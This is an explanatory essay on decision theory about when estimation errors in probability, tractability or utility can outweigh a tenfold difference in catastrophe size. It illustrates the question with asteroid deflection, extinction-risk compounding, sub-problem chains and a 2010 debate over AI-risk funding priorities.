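# Whether a small error in estimated utility or probability can outweigh a tenfold difference in the size of a catastrophe

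## How catastrophes are compared by expected value

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of the world's population or does damage on that scale. The usual examples are a nuclear war, a severe pandemic and the impact of a large asteroid. Governments, foundations and private donors can pay for work that makes such events less likely, but they cannot afford to address every risk, so they have to decide what to fund first. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a method, which is to multiply how bad the catastrophe would be by how likely it is and by the share of that likelihood the work could remove.

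Most of the numbers multiplied in an expected value calculation are guesses. One catastrophe may be ten times as bad as another, but whether that difference settles which should get the money depends on how wrong the other guesses are.

### Expected value and its three factors

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists often use "utility" to mean value as measured by the person choosing. Suppose one dam has a 1 percent chance of bursting next year, which would kill 500 people, and a second has a 10 percent chance of bursting, which would kill 20. The expected loss is 5 lives at the first dam (0.01 × 500) and 2 lives at the second (0.1 × 20). On this reasoning, an engineer who can repair only one should repair the first, even though the second is ten times as likely to burst.

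Not everyone accepts that people should go by averages when the stakes are high. The blogger Alexander Kruel, in *People neglect small probability events*, quotes the mathematician John Baez, who holds that averages matter when someone makes the same small bet over and over, but that caution may be wiser when nobody can repeat the bet. A commenter replied that the theory already allows for caution, because a cautious person can value each further gain less than the one before and still maximise expected utility. That works well for money but is more awkward for lives, because it seems to make the second life saved worth less than the first. Another commenter, however, argued that the utilities of saved lives do not simply add up. Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that risk-avoidance can be a good reason to divide a donation among several charities.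 Despite these doubts, the simple method treats ten times the deaths as ten times as bad.

To compare catastrophes in this way one needs three numbers. The *size* of a catastrophe, L, is the value lost if it happens. Its probability, p, is the chance that it happens within some stated period, often a century. The *tractability* of the risk, f, is the fraction of the risk that one more unit of resources removes, where the unit can be anything convenient, say ten million dollars. The product is the *marginal value* of the work, the expected value that one more unit adds:

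marginal value = L × p × f

The formula is marginal, meaning that it concerns the next ten million dollars and not the whole budget. Normally f falls as funders use up the cheapest measures, so a terrible risk that already has plenty of money may be a poor place for more. But a neglected risk is not automatically a good place for it. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns against simply favouring whichever risk gets the least attention, since people may be ignoring it because they know that nothing can be done. In that case f is close to zero, and the product will be small however large or probable the catastrophe is.

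Suppose catastrophe A would kill a billion people and catastrophe B would kill a hundred million. A is larger by an *order of magnitude*, or a factor of ten. Suppose also that each has a 1 percent chance of happening this century, and that ten million dollars would remove a thousandth of either risk. The marginal value of spending that money on A is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 10,000 lives in expectation. For B it is 1,000. Because the probability and the fraction of risk removed are the same for both, the marginal values differ by the same factor of ten as the death tolls.

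Suppose the funder had misjudged B. Its probability is really 5 percent, and ten million dollars would remove three thousandths of that probability. B's marginal value is then 100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.003, or 15,000 lives, which exceeds the marginal value of the catastrophe ten times its size. The higher probability alone would have raised B's value only to 5,000, and the higher tractability alone to 3,000. Neither correction would have changed the ranking by itself, but together they do because the factors multiply. The *reversal threshold* is the factor by which an estimate must be wrong before the ranking changes. With the original numbers, it was ten.

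### Three ways of stating an error

The correction from 1 percent to 5 percent was small in percentage points, only four out of a possible hundred, but large as a proportion, since the new figure is five times the old one. An error measured in percentage points is an *absolute error*. A *relative error* is an error stated as a proportion of the true value, and here it is easiest to give it as a factor, such as "too low by a factor of five" or "too high by a factor of two".

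The remaining scale is *log-odds*, the logarithm of an event's odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. In base ten, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten. Statisticians like this scale because a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a fixed factor (how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false). Equal steps in log-odds therefore correspond to equal amounts of evidence, whatever the starting odds.

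The same error of 0.9 percentage points looks quite different at three places on the range:

| True probability | Estimate | Error in percentage points | Estimate divided by true value | Shift in log-odds (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Marginal value is proportional to the probability p, so the effect of an error in p on the ranking depends on the error's relative size. If the true probability is one in a thousand, overestimating it by 0.9 percentage points multiplies the estimated marginal value by ten, enough to cancel a tenfold difference in size. If the true probability is 50 percent, the same error changes the estimate by about 2 percent.

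The scales diverge when a catastrophe is nearly certain. Moving someone from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much evidence as moving them from 0.1 to 1 percent, yet it hardly changes the marginal value. But the chance of escaping the catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a tenfold relative error. A calculation that uses the chance of success rather than the chance of disaster has to use this relative error.

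This also applies to tractability. If a researcher expects a project to remove "about 1 percent of the risk, give or take a percentage point," the effect could be anything from zero to twice what they expect. The estimate sounds precise only because its error is given in percentage points, which are the wrong scale for it.

### Where a tenfold difference in size comes from

The most obvious difference in size between catastrophes is the number of deaths. The world has a little over eight billion people, so if only people now living count, a disaster that kills everyone is about eight times as large as one that kills a billion, just short of a tenfold difference.

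Economists often measure the size of a catastrophe in this way and then put a price on it. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, starts from the value that American government agencies place on an average American's life when they set safety policy, which is on the order of $10 million or more. At $10 million a life, reducing one person's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000. The paper cites a similar earlier model of Covid-19 by Hall, Jones and Klenow, which assumed a death rate of 0.44 percent and implied that society would pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. L can therefore be very large even if it counts only people who are already alive.

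Counting future people considerably changes how catastrophes compare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an *existential risk* roughly as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It contrasts such risks with "endurable" ones, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. Bostrom calls these extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them.

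The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk* opens with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and complete extinction. He asked whether the gap between peace and the war is greater than the gap between the war and extinction. Measured in deaths, the first gap is 99 times the second. Parfit thought the second was far greater, because only extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

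On Parfit's view, the size of a disaster short of extinction is L = D + q × V, where D is the loss in the disaster itself, V is the value of the future that extinction would forfeit, and q is the probability that humanity never recovers. If q × V is far greater than D, the disaster is roughly q times as large as extinction. If q is one in ten, extinction is then about ten times as large as the disaster.

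A tenfold difference of this sort is therefore an uncertain probability expressed as a ratio, rather than an independent measurement. If the chance of permanent collapse is three in ten, extinction is only about three times as large as the disaster, and if it is one in a thousand, extinction is about a thousand times as large, as long as q × V still outweighs D. People also disagree by enormous factors about V, but V cancels out of the comparison once it is large enough.

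Two extinction risks are nearly the same size. An asteroid and an engineered virus that would each kill everyone would destroy the same future. One may strike some decades before the other, but that is unlikely to make a tenfold difference. When L is equal for both risks, their ranking depends on p × f, and p and f are the numbers people know least about.

Comparisons go wrong when people compare the probabilities of two catastrophes without checking that the catastrophes are the same size. A LessWrong discussion, *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk*, concerns a paper in which Martin Hellman puts the failure rate of nuclear deterrence on the order of 1 percent a year. A commenter objected that asteroids and nuclear weapons were not quite comparable, because a failure of deterrence does not necessarily mean human extinction. To compare Hellman's figure with the probability of an extinction-level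 asteroid, one would first have to multiply it by the chance that a failure of deterrence leads to extinction.

### The request for numbers in 2010

People argued over such comparisons well before anyone wrote them out in full. One argument, in 2010, concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that prioritised the danger from advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

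In a comment that August on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), Paul Crowley suggested that anyone who values total utility would find it hard to see how the best charity for people alive today could match even a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Another reader, Robert Daoust, replied that he also valued total utility to some extent, but still preferred actual benefits to reducing what were only risks. Crowley's suggestion rests almost entirely on L. It may be a good argument for working on existential risks in general, but it doesn't help in choosing among them, because L is about the same for all of them.

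*Other Existential Risks*, from the same month, pressed this point. It restated the institute's position as a claim about the margin, that an organisation with its resources could best prevent global catastrophe by promoting safe AI and working against unsafe AI. The post argued that any case for this claim must be a quantitative comparison with the effects of working on other existential risks, and that the institute had not published one. The post was partly a response to Kruel, who had complained in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* that the institute's estimates seemed to support one another like a castle in the air.

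Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, then turned the complaint into a specific request. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, posted on 1 November 2010, XiXiDu (2010) asked the institute to state "concisely and mathematically" the decision procedure behind its choice of priority, with its subjective probabilities and the reasoning that led to them. His list of topics for the paper began with a comparison with other existential risks. He also wanted it to cover the harm that slowing AI research might do and whether provably safe AI was feasible, which is a question about f. One model he suggested was work by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok on asteroid deflection as a public good.

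A commenter called jimrandomh told him to expect disappointment. One can break a risk into small pieces, guess a probability for each and multiply them, he wrote, but the guesses are only order-of-magnitude estimates that come from human intuition. David Gerard, another commenter, wrote that a made-up number is still made up after one has run it through a formula. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected that a formal version of the argument would yield a range of probabilities too broad to support either alarm or complacency.

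XiXiDu replied that he wanted formulas with variables, not probabilities that would survive academic peer review. Readers could then put in their own values and compare the risk from AI with that from global warming, for example. This seems a fair answer. A formula does not improve the guesses that go into it, but it shows which of them the ranking depends on, and two people who disagree can use it to find out whether they differ over p or over f.

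In the discussion, Carl Shulman recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI development by 2100 near 50 percent, and the chance of existential catastrophe near 20 percent if that happened. Together these make about 10 percent, which in Shulman's account made AI the most likely of the known existential risks. But this is an estimate of p alone, and calculating the marginal value of a donation also requires an estimate of how much of that 10 percent the donation could remove.

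The inputs are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an estimate that is right to the nearest power of ten may still be too high or too low by a factor of about three (the square root of ten is roughly 3.2). If a funder overestimates the probability of one catastrophe by that much and underestimates the probability of another by as much, the ratio between the two probabilities is wrong by a factor of ten.

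## When an error can cancel a factor of ten

If a funder overestimates one factor in L × p × f by 10 percent, the estimated marginal value is 10 percent too high. This error cannot cancel a tenfold difference in size. Suppose catastrophe A is ten times as large as catastrophe B, and the funder estimates that they are otherwise alike. If A's probability is actually 10 percent lower than estimated, A's marginal value is still nine times B's.

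A small error can outweigh a tenfold difference in the size of a catastrophe only if the calculation involves more than simple multiplication, or if the error looks small only because of the scale used to state it. This can happen when a probability is close to zero, an act does nearly as much harm as good, a rate compounds over a long period, or success depends on passing a threshold.

### Errors in a plain product

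Let a and b be the estimated marginal values of work on A and on B. Suppose that a is j times its true value and b is k times its true value, so that a number above one means an overestimate and a number below one an underestimate. Dividing each estimate by its error gives the true values, and their ratio is

true ratio = (a / b) × (k / j)

The ranking changes when the true ratio falls below one, which happens when j / k is greater than a / b, the ratio of the two estimates. If A looks ten times as good as B, B is actually better only if the errors favour A by a factor of more than ten. An error that affects both options equally doesn't change the ranking, because then j equals k. A funder who values every life three times too highly will overestimate both A and B but still rank them correctly.

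Stating the threshold as a factor of ten is safer than stating it as a percentage, because the percentage depends on which option the error concerns. A's tenfold lead disappears if its true utility or probability is 90 percent lower than estimated, or if B's is 900 percent higher.

Officials who appraise public spending look for the same threshold. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a guide for British civil servants, calls it the *switching value*, the value an input would have to take for an option to stop being worth its cost. Health economists use threshold analysis, which YHEC (2016), a health economics consultancy, defines as a search for the tipping point at which the decision would change. *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives a rough scale in which an input is sensitive if a change of 10 to 50 percent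 leads to a different choice, and very sensitive if a change of less than 10 percent does. By that standard, a tenfold lead in a plain product of factors is not sensitive to any single factor.

Several errors can do together what one cannot. If n factors are each wrong by a factor of k, all in the direction that favours A, the combined error is k multiplied by itself n times. It reaches ten as follows:

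| Error in each factor | Factors that must be wrong | Combined error | Chance that all of them favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 25 | 10.8 | 1 in 34 million |
| 50 percent | 6 | 11.4 | 1 in 64 |
| A factor of two | 4 | 16 | 1 in 16 |

The last column assumes that each error is independent and equally likely to favour either option. A comparison of two catastrophes has only six inputs (L, p and f for each). If all six errors favoured A, with its numbers too high and B's too low, errors of 10 percent would multiply to a factor of less than 1.8, so they can never cancel a factor of ten. Errors of 50 percent can do so only if all six favour A.

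Errors of a factor of two are more worrying. If all six inputs are wrong by that much in random directions, the ranking reverses when at least five of the errors favour A. The chance of this is 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. It is higher if the errors are connected, and an enthusiast for A may well overestimate its size, probability and tractability together.

### Probabilities close to zero

An overestimate of one percentage point hardly matters when the estimate is 50 percent, but it makes an estimate of 1.1 percent eleven times too high. If p is the estimate and e is the amount by which it is too high, both in percentage points, then

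factor of error = p / (p − e)

If the estimated probability p is too high by e, it overstates the true probability by a factor of p / (p − e), which equals ten when e is nine tenths of p. An overestimate of one percentage point can therefore cancel a tenfold difference in size only if the estimate was about 1.1 percent or lower. If the estimate is too low by e, the factor is (p + e) / p, and an error of one percentage point can cancel the difference only if the estimate was about 0.11 percent or lower.

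In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro compared deaths from asteroid impacts with deaths from smoking. They estimated that an impact causing a global catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking killed about 3 million people a year at the time, a thousand times as many. The two averages would be equal if the annual probability of such an impact were 0.2 percent instead of 0.0002 percent, so an error of less than a fifth of a percentage point would cancel a factor of a thousand.

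Nobody could make that error by accident, though. A probability of 0.2 percent a year means a global catastrophe about every 500 years, and written history would record several of them. Astronomers use telescope searches and craters on the Earth and the Moon to estimate how common dangerous asteroids are. Their estimates might be wrong by a factor of two or three, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

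A large relative error is much easier to make when there is no past record, such as craters, to count. Someone who puts the chance of a new kind of disaster at "about 1 percent" may have no way of telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent, since both just mean "unlikely". *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) gives an extreme case. A stranger who claims magical powers offers Pascal 10^18 days of happy life for his wallet, which is worth one such day to him. If the chance that the stranger is honest is 10^-16, the offer is worth 100 days and Pascal should accept. If the chance is 10^-19, it is worth a tenth of a day and he should refuse. Pascal's friend calls confusing the two probabilities a very small mistake, but it changes the offer's expected value a thousandfold.

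Dividing by a number close to zero causes similar trouble. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a programme that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. On average it saves 100, at $100 a life. But someone who works out the cost per life in each case and then averages the three results gets about $3,400. The post's remedy is to average lives per dollar instead, which keeps the uncertain number out of the denominator. The $3,400 figure is also very sensitive to the worst case. If that case saves two lives rather than one, the figure falls by about half, although the expected number of lives saved rises by only a third of a life.

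### Benefits minus harms

Most efforts to prevent a catastrophe also do some harm, if only because they use up money. If G is the good an act does and H is the harm, its net value is N = G − H. A relative error in G then causes a larger relative error in N:

relative error in N = relative error in G × G / (G − H)

Suppose an act does 1.0 of good and 0.9 of harm. The net value is 0.1, and G / (G − H) is ten. If the good is 10 percent less than estimated, the net value is zero. This is the main way a small error in utility can decide a comparison. Numerical analysts call it catastrophic cancellation, a term unrelated to disasters. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers gives a much smaller number but leaves their errors, which can be large relative to the result.

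A rival act that does 0.01 of good and no harm has a tenth of this act's estimated net value. If this act's good is 9 percent lower than estimated, its net value is 0.91 − 0.9, or 0.01, the same as the rival's. If its good is more than 10 percent lower, it does more harm than good. A larger scale can't make its net value positive then, because multiplying everything by ten makes the loss ten times as large.

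A small error can easily eliminate a narrow net benefit, but it cannot turn one into a large benefit. If the good is 10 percent greater than estimated, the net value only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. To multiply the net value by ten, the good would have to be 1.9, which is 90 percent more than estimated.

HM Treasury's worked example of an ordinary budget is "Option Willow", an imaginary plan to improve a public service, with lifetime benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million. The net value is £581,000, so a shortfall of about 16 percent in the benefits would reduce it to zero. A 29 percent overrun on the initial investment, from £2 million to its switching value of £2.582 million, would do the same. But if the equipment costs 40 percent more than planned in every year, the net value falls by only about a quarter, because equipment is a small part of the total. The Treasury's upper-bound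 correction for over-optimism about the capital cost of unusual civil engineering projects is 66 percent, and an overrun of half that on the initial investment would make Willow's net value negative.

Asteroid deflection is a more serious case, because the harm is a catastrophe of the same kind as the one it prevents. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that any method of pushing an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto it. If s is the probability of a natural impact that a deflection system would remove, and m is the probability of an impact that it would add through misuse, then

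net value = L × (s − m)

The size L multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect whether the system does more good than harm. If s is 0.02 percent a century and m is 0.018 percent, the system does slightly more good than harm. If m is about 11 percent higher, the benefit is gone, whether the asteroid would kill a billion people or everyone.

Sagan and Ostro thought that m was unknown but probably much higher than s. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* retells Sagan's reasoning and adds a worry others have since raised, that a deflection might accidentally send the asteroid somewhere new. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites deflection as a case where safety research may increase the danger. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, however, that asteroids would make poor weapons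 for most states, partly because a country able to deflect asteroids could push an incoming one away again. (SSSB stands for small Solar System body.) It acknowledges that these reassurances may weaken over longer periods.

These writers disagree about the sign of s − m, and a more careful estimate of m seems unlikely to settle the matter. The value of m depends on who will hold power and rockets decades from now, and nobody can forecast that to within 11 percent. Sagan and Ostro preferred to avoid the gamble by putting off building deflection systems until someone found an asteroid on a collision course, which they expected to happen decades before impact. They supported a telescope survey that would find more than 95 percent of the threatening objects within 30 years for $300 million. But they thought even the survey carried a risk, because a full catalogue would make it easier to find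 an asteroid to misuse. Among the 100 or so large asteroids then known, about one a century would pass close enough to be a candidate. With nearly all of the estimated 2,000 catalogued, the wait might be only a few years.

### Compounding over long periods

An error in a rate grows when the rate applies again and again. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries, S, is the sum of these chances. Surviving the first century brings that century itself and then the same prospects again, so S = (1 − r) × (1 + S), which gives

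expected further centuries = (1 − r) / r

The expected number of further centuries is 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent a century and 99 if it is 1 percent, so a difference of 0.9 percentage points changes the expected length of the future by a factor of about ten. If the risk is 20 percent, which some writers on existential risk accept for the present century, the expected number is only four.

In this model, the size, probability and tractability of a catastrophe are linked. If every century is worth v and the risk of extinction per century is r, extinction forfeits a future worth about v / r, so a higher r makes the catastrophe smaller as well as more likely. Thorstad considers an act that removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The act lowers the probability of extinction this century by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v / r, or f × v.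 Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Underestimating r tenfold makes the future look ten times as valuable and extinction this century look a tenth as likely, so the two errors cancel.

They don't cancel if the act removes a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of 0.05 points is worth half a century of human life when r is 0.1 percent, but only a twentieth of a century when r is 1 percent. Nor do they cancel if later centuries are worth more than this one. Thorstad also considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The factors in this table are approximate and hold for small r:

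| Growth in the value of a century | Value of the whole future | Error in r that changes it tenfold | Value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk | Error in r that changes it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | v(1 − r)/r | 10 | fv | None |
| Linear | v(1 − r)/r² | 3.2 | fv/r | 10 |
| Quadratic | v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³ | 2.2 | fv(2 − r)/r² | 3.2 |

With quadratic growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if r is 20 percent, and 495 times as much if r is 2 percent. Compounding amplifies even relative errors here, so a risk estimate that is off by a factor of slightly more than three changes the value of the work tenfold.

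Real estimates of r differ by more than that. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. Stern's rate implies about 1,000 further years on average, and a tenth of it implies about 10,000. If the two rates are equally credible, the expected future is the average of these two futures, or about 5,500 years. That corresponds to a rate of 0.018 percent, which, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, is much closer to the lower estimate. Averaging the two rates instead would give the mistaken answer of about 1,800 years.

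The same reply quotes an objection from the philosopher Nick Beckstead that applies to the whole model. He thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Assuming a constant risk implies such an extreme probability. At 0.1 percent a century, the chance of lasting a billion years is less than 1 in 10^4,000.

Many who think the present risk is high expect it to fall later. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and gives a version of the formula for it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during a dangerous period of two centuries. If the later risk is 0.1 percent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 times the present century. If the later risk is 1 percent, it is worth 1.6 times. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in the later risk again changes the value by a factor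 of ten. The length of the dangerous period matters too, since each extra century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8. About ten extra centuries reduce the value of lowering this century's risk tenfold.

The choice between these models can matter more than any number in them. In the blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad mentions an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early asteroid detection saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. He thinks such estimates overstate cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, and that they will be too optimistic unless the time of perils hypothesis is true. If he is right, the mistake is assuming that risk will fall, and a more accurate estimate of today's risk would do little to correct it.

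Growth rates compound as risks do. If two forecasts of annual economic growth differ by 0.1 percentage points, the economies they predict differ in size by a factor of ten after about 2,300 years. With a difference of one point, this takes about 230 years. Most public decisions are based on shorter periods. HM Treasury gives rates for discounting future costs and benefits over as long as 125 years, and an error of one point in the rate changes the present value of a cost or benefit 125 years away by a factor of about 3.4. Compounded errors therefore cancel tenfold differences mainly for people who give weight to the distant future, as those who work on existential risk often do.

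### Thresholds

So far the result has changed smoothly with the input, if sometimes very fast. With a threshold it jumps. Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources at which it is solved, and that spending less than D achieves nothing. With a budget of B,

value = L if B is at least D, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 and can solve a problem only if its difficulty is no greater than the budget. Problem A has size 10 and an estimated difficulty of 90, while problem B has size 1 and a difficulty of 50. The funder cannot afford both and chooses A. If A's difficulty is really 110, about 22 percent more than estimated, the money achieves nothing and would have been better spent on B, even if A had been a thousand times as large. An error of just over 11 percent would have been enough, because it would have put A's difficulty above 100.

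The position of the estimate relative to the threshold matters more than the size of the error. If the funder had estimated A's difficulty at 40, the true difficulty could have been twice that and the funder would still have succeeded. Overestimates can also do harm. A funder who puts the difficulty at 110 when it is really 90 will give up on a problem that the budget could have solved.

Few problems are this abrupt, since half a vaccination campaign still protects some people. A funder who knows that D is uncertain also faces a probability of success rather than a yes or no, which makes the jump less sharp. But physical thresholds exist. Sagan and Ostro estimate that an asteroid must be about 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe rather than only local devastation, a figure they describe as rough and conservative. An impact of that size would probably end agriculture and kill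 more than a billion people. An astronomer who measures a 1.6-kilometre asteroid at 1.4 kilometres is off by about 12 percent, and may have classified a global threat as a local one.

Sagan and Ostro describe another threshold in deflection. A single push that changes an asteroid's speed by more than about one metre per second would break it apart. Engineers cannot know exactly how powerful a nuclear explosion will be or how firmly the asteroid holds together, so one large push might exceed that limit. Sagan and Ostro therefore recommend a series of smaller explosions, with measurements after each one, so that engineers do not need to know the exact threshold in advance.

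### Testing a claim that a small error decides

When someone claims that a small error would reverse a comparison, the first step is to find the reversal threshold by dividing the larger estimate by the smaller. The second is to express the supposed error as a factor. For example, a critic who says that the probability of A might be 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent has to show that a tenfold error is plausible.

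If the error's factor is smaller than the threshold, it can cancel the tenfold difference only if something in the calculation amplifies it. One can check this by changing the input by 1 percent and recomputing the result. In a plain product, the result also changes by 1 percent. A 1 percent change in benefits changes the net value of Option Willow by about 6 percent, and that of the act with 1.0 of good and 0.9 of harm by 10 percent. With quadratic growth, a 1 percent change in r changes the value of the future by about 3 percent. If nothing amplifies the error, the claim that it cancels the difference is wrong. Someone who prioritizes B over a catastrophe ten times its size because B's tractability "could easily be 30 percent higher" has raised B's value by only 30 percent, but it would have to rise by 900 percent to match the larger catastrophe.

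Changing an input by 1 percent will not reveal a threshold, because the decision stays the same until the input crosses it. It is therefore worth changing each input until the decision changes, and then asking whether the estimate could be that far off. The Open University's *Modelling sensitivity analysis*, from a finance course, teaches students to do this with a spreadsheet. They find how far each input must move to bring a project's net value to zero, then look for the input that needs the smallest change. In the course's example, that input is the corporate tax rate, which only has to rise from 28 percent to about 31 percent.

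Changing one input at a time can still miss errors that matter only in combination. Each of the six inputs to a comparison can be wrong by 50 percent without coming close to reversing a tenfold lead on its own, but together the six errors can reverse it. Someone who has reason to think that the same person's enthusiasm influenced all six inputs should change them together.

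## Underestimating the difficulty of one sub-problem

People rarely estimate the probability or the tractability of a catastrophe in a single step. They usually break it into *sub-problems*, tasks that must all succeed for the whole effort to succeed, and judge each of them separately. A vaccine will stop a new pandemic, for example, only if scientists design one that works, regulators approve it, factories make enough doses and people agree to take it. If q1 is the chance of solving one sub-problem, q2 the chance of solving the next given that the one before it went well, and so on for n sub-problems, then the chance that the whole effort succeeds is

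P = q1 × q2 × … × qn

The estimate is a simple product, so an error in one factor changes the result by the same proportion. People can easily misjudge the chance of solving a hard problem by a factor of ten, and one such mistake is enough to offset a tenfold difference in the size of a catastrophe.

### One hard step in a chain

Suppose an effort to prevent catastrophe A must solve four sub-problems. The funder gives three of them an 80 percent chance each and the fourth a 50 percent chance, so P is 25.6 percent. If the fourth really has a 5 percent chance, P is 2.56 percent. The effort is then worth a tenth of what the funder thought, which offsets A being ten times larger than catastrophe B. Knowing the other three chances exactly would not reduce this tenfold error, because they cancel when the estimated P is divided by the true P.

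Judging a 5 percent chance to be 50 percent is a tenfold error, but it may not feel that large, because people often call the odds of solving a problem "about even" when they have no idea what the odds are.

Several smaller errors can together have the same effect. If the funder gives each of four stages a 90 percent chance, P is 66 percent. If the true chance of each is 50 percent, P is really about 6 percent. Each estimate is too high by a factor of only 1.8, but together they make P about 10.5 times too high. Overlooking a sub-problem is the same as giving it a 100 percent chance, so if its true chance is 10 percent, the omission alone makes P ten times too high.

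A funder can underestimate a stage's chance of success only by a limited factor, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. If the funder's estimate is 50 percent, the true chance can be at most twice as high, and if it is 90 percent, at most about 1.11 times as high. But the true chance can be lower than either estimate by any factor. A chain of confident estimates can therefore greatly overestimate the overall chance of success, but can underestimate it only slightly.

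A funder with time to check only one estimate should usually check the lowest, because an error of a few percentage points changes it by the largest proportion. High estimates are also worth checking if they are high only because nobody has looked closely.

Progress on the easier sub-problems is weak evidence of progress on the whole. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on problems of unknown difficulty, notes that essentially all of the difficulty may lie in one sub-question. If nine of ten sub-problems each had a 90 percent chance of being solved and the tenth has a 5 percent chance, solving the nine raises P only from about 2 percent to 5 percent, even though the team may seem almost finished.

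### Difficult dangers and difficult remedies

A sub-problem can be an obstacle either to a catastrophe or to preventing one. People often confuse the two when they argue that something "is harder than it looks", although the consequences differ.

Suppose a man-made catastrophe can happen only if someone builds a technology that does not yet exist. A funder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build it this century, when the true chance is 5 percent. The funder's estimate of p, the probability of the catastrophe, is then ten times too high. If f, the fraction of the risk that ten million dollars would remove, is the same at both probabilities, the funder's estimate of f is still correct. The estimated marginal value, L × p × f, is therefore also ten times too high, and the funder will spend too much on reducing this risk.

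The effect is less simple when the hard sub-problem belongs to the remedy. Let h be the chance that the danger arises, and let P be the chance that people have a working remedy in time. The catastrophe happens if the danger arises and the remedy fails, so

p = h × (1 − P)

A funder who underestimates the difficulty of the remedy puts P too high and therefore p too low. But that funder may also expect too much from extra money, which makes f too high.

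Suppose h is 20 percent and the remedy has one hard sub-problem. The funder puts the chance of solving it at 50 percent, and the chance of solving all the others is 80 percent, so the funder concludes that P is 40 percent and p is 12 percent. If the true chance of solving the hard sub-problem is 5 percent, P is 4 percent and p is 19.2 percent. The risk is then 1.6 times as high as the funder believes.

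Suppose ten million dollars spent on the other sub-problems would raise their chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. The funder expects this to raise P by one percentage point (half of two), but it would actually raise P by a tenth of a point. The funder therefore expects to remove about 1.7 percent of the risk but would remove about 0.1 percent, so the estimate of f is 16 times too high. The estimate of p is 1.6 times too low, which partly offsets this error and leaves the estimated marginal value ten times too high.

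This is no accident of the numbers. If the money raises P by g, it removes a fraction g / (1 − P) of the risk, and

marginal value = L × h × (1 − P) × g / (1 − P) = L × h × g

The term 1 − P cancels, so the result depends on how wrong the funder is about g, the gain in the chance of success. When the money goes to the easier sub-problems, g is proportional to the chance of solving the hard one, so a tenfold error in that chance produces a tenfold error in g.

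The error can also make a funder undervalue the work. A funder might put the remedy's chance of working, P, at 95 percent when it is really 50 percent. This time the money goes to the hard sub-problem itself, and ten million dollars would remove a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. The funder expects this to raise P by half a percentage point, but it would actually raise P by five, so the estimated marginal value is ten times too low. The funder neglects the catastrophe because the problem seems nearly solved. If the greater difficulty also made the money ten times less effective, so that it removed only a hundredth of the remaining chance of failure, the two errors would cancel.

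| What the funder underestimates | Where the money goes | Error in p | Error in f | Error in marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of creating the danger (judged 50%, truly 5%) | Any remedy that removes a fixed fraction of the risk | 10 times too high | None | 10 times too high |
| Difficulty of one part of the remedy (judged 50%, truly 5%) | The other parts | 1.6 times too low | 16 times too high | 10 times too high |
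| Difficulty of a remedy that seems nearly certain (judged 95%, truly 50%) | The hard part, removing a tenth of the remaining chance of failure | 10 times too low | None | 10 times too low |

Knowing that a remedy is harder than people think is therefore not enough to decide whether to fund it. The funder also needs to know whether money makes the hard part more likely to succeed.

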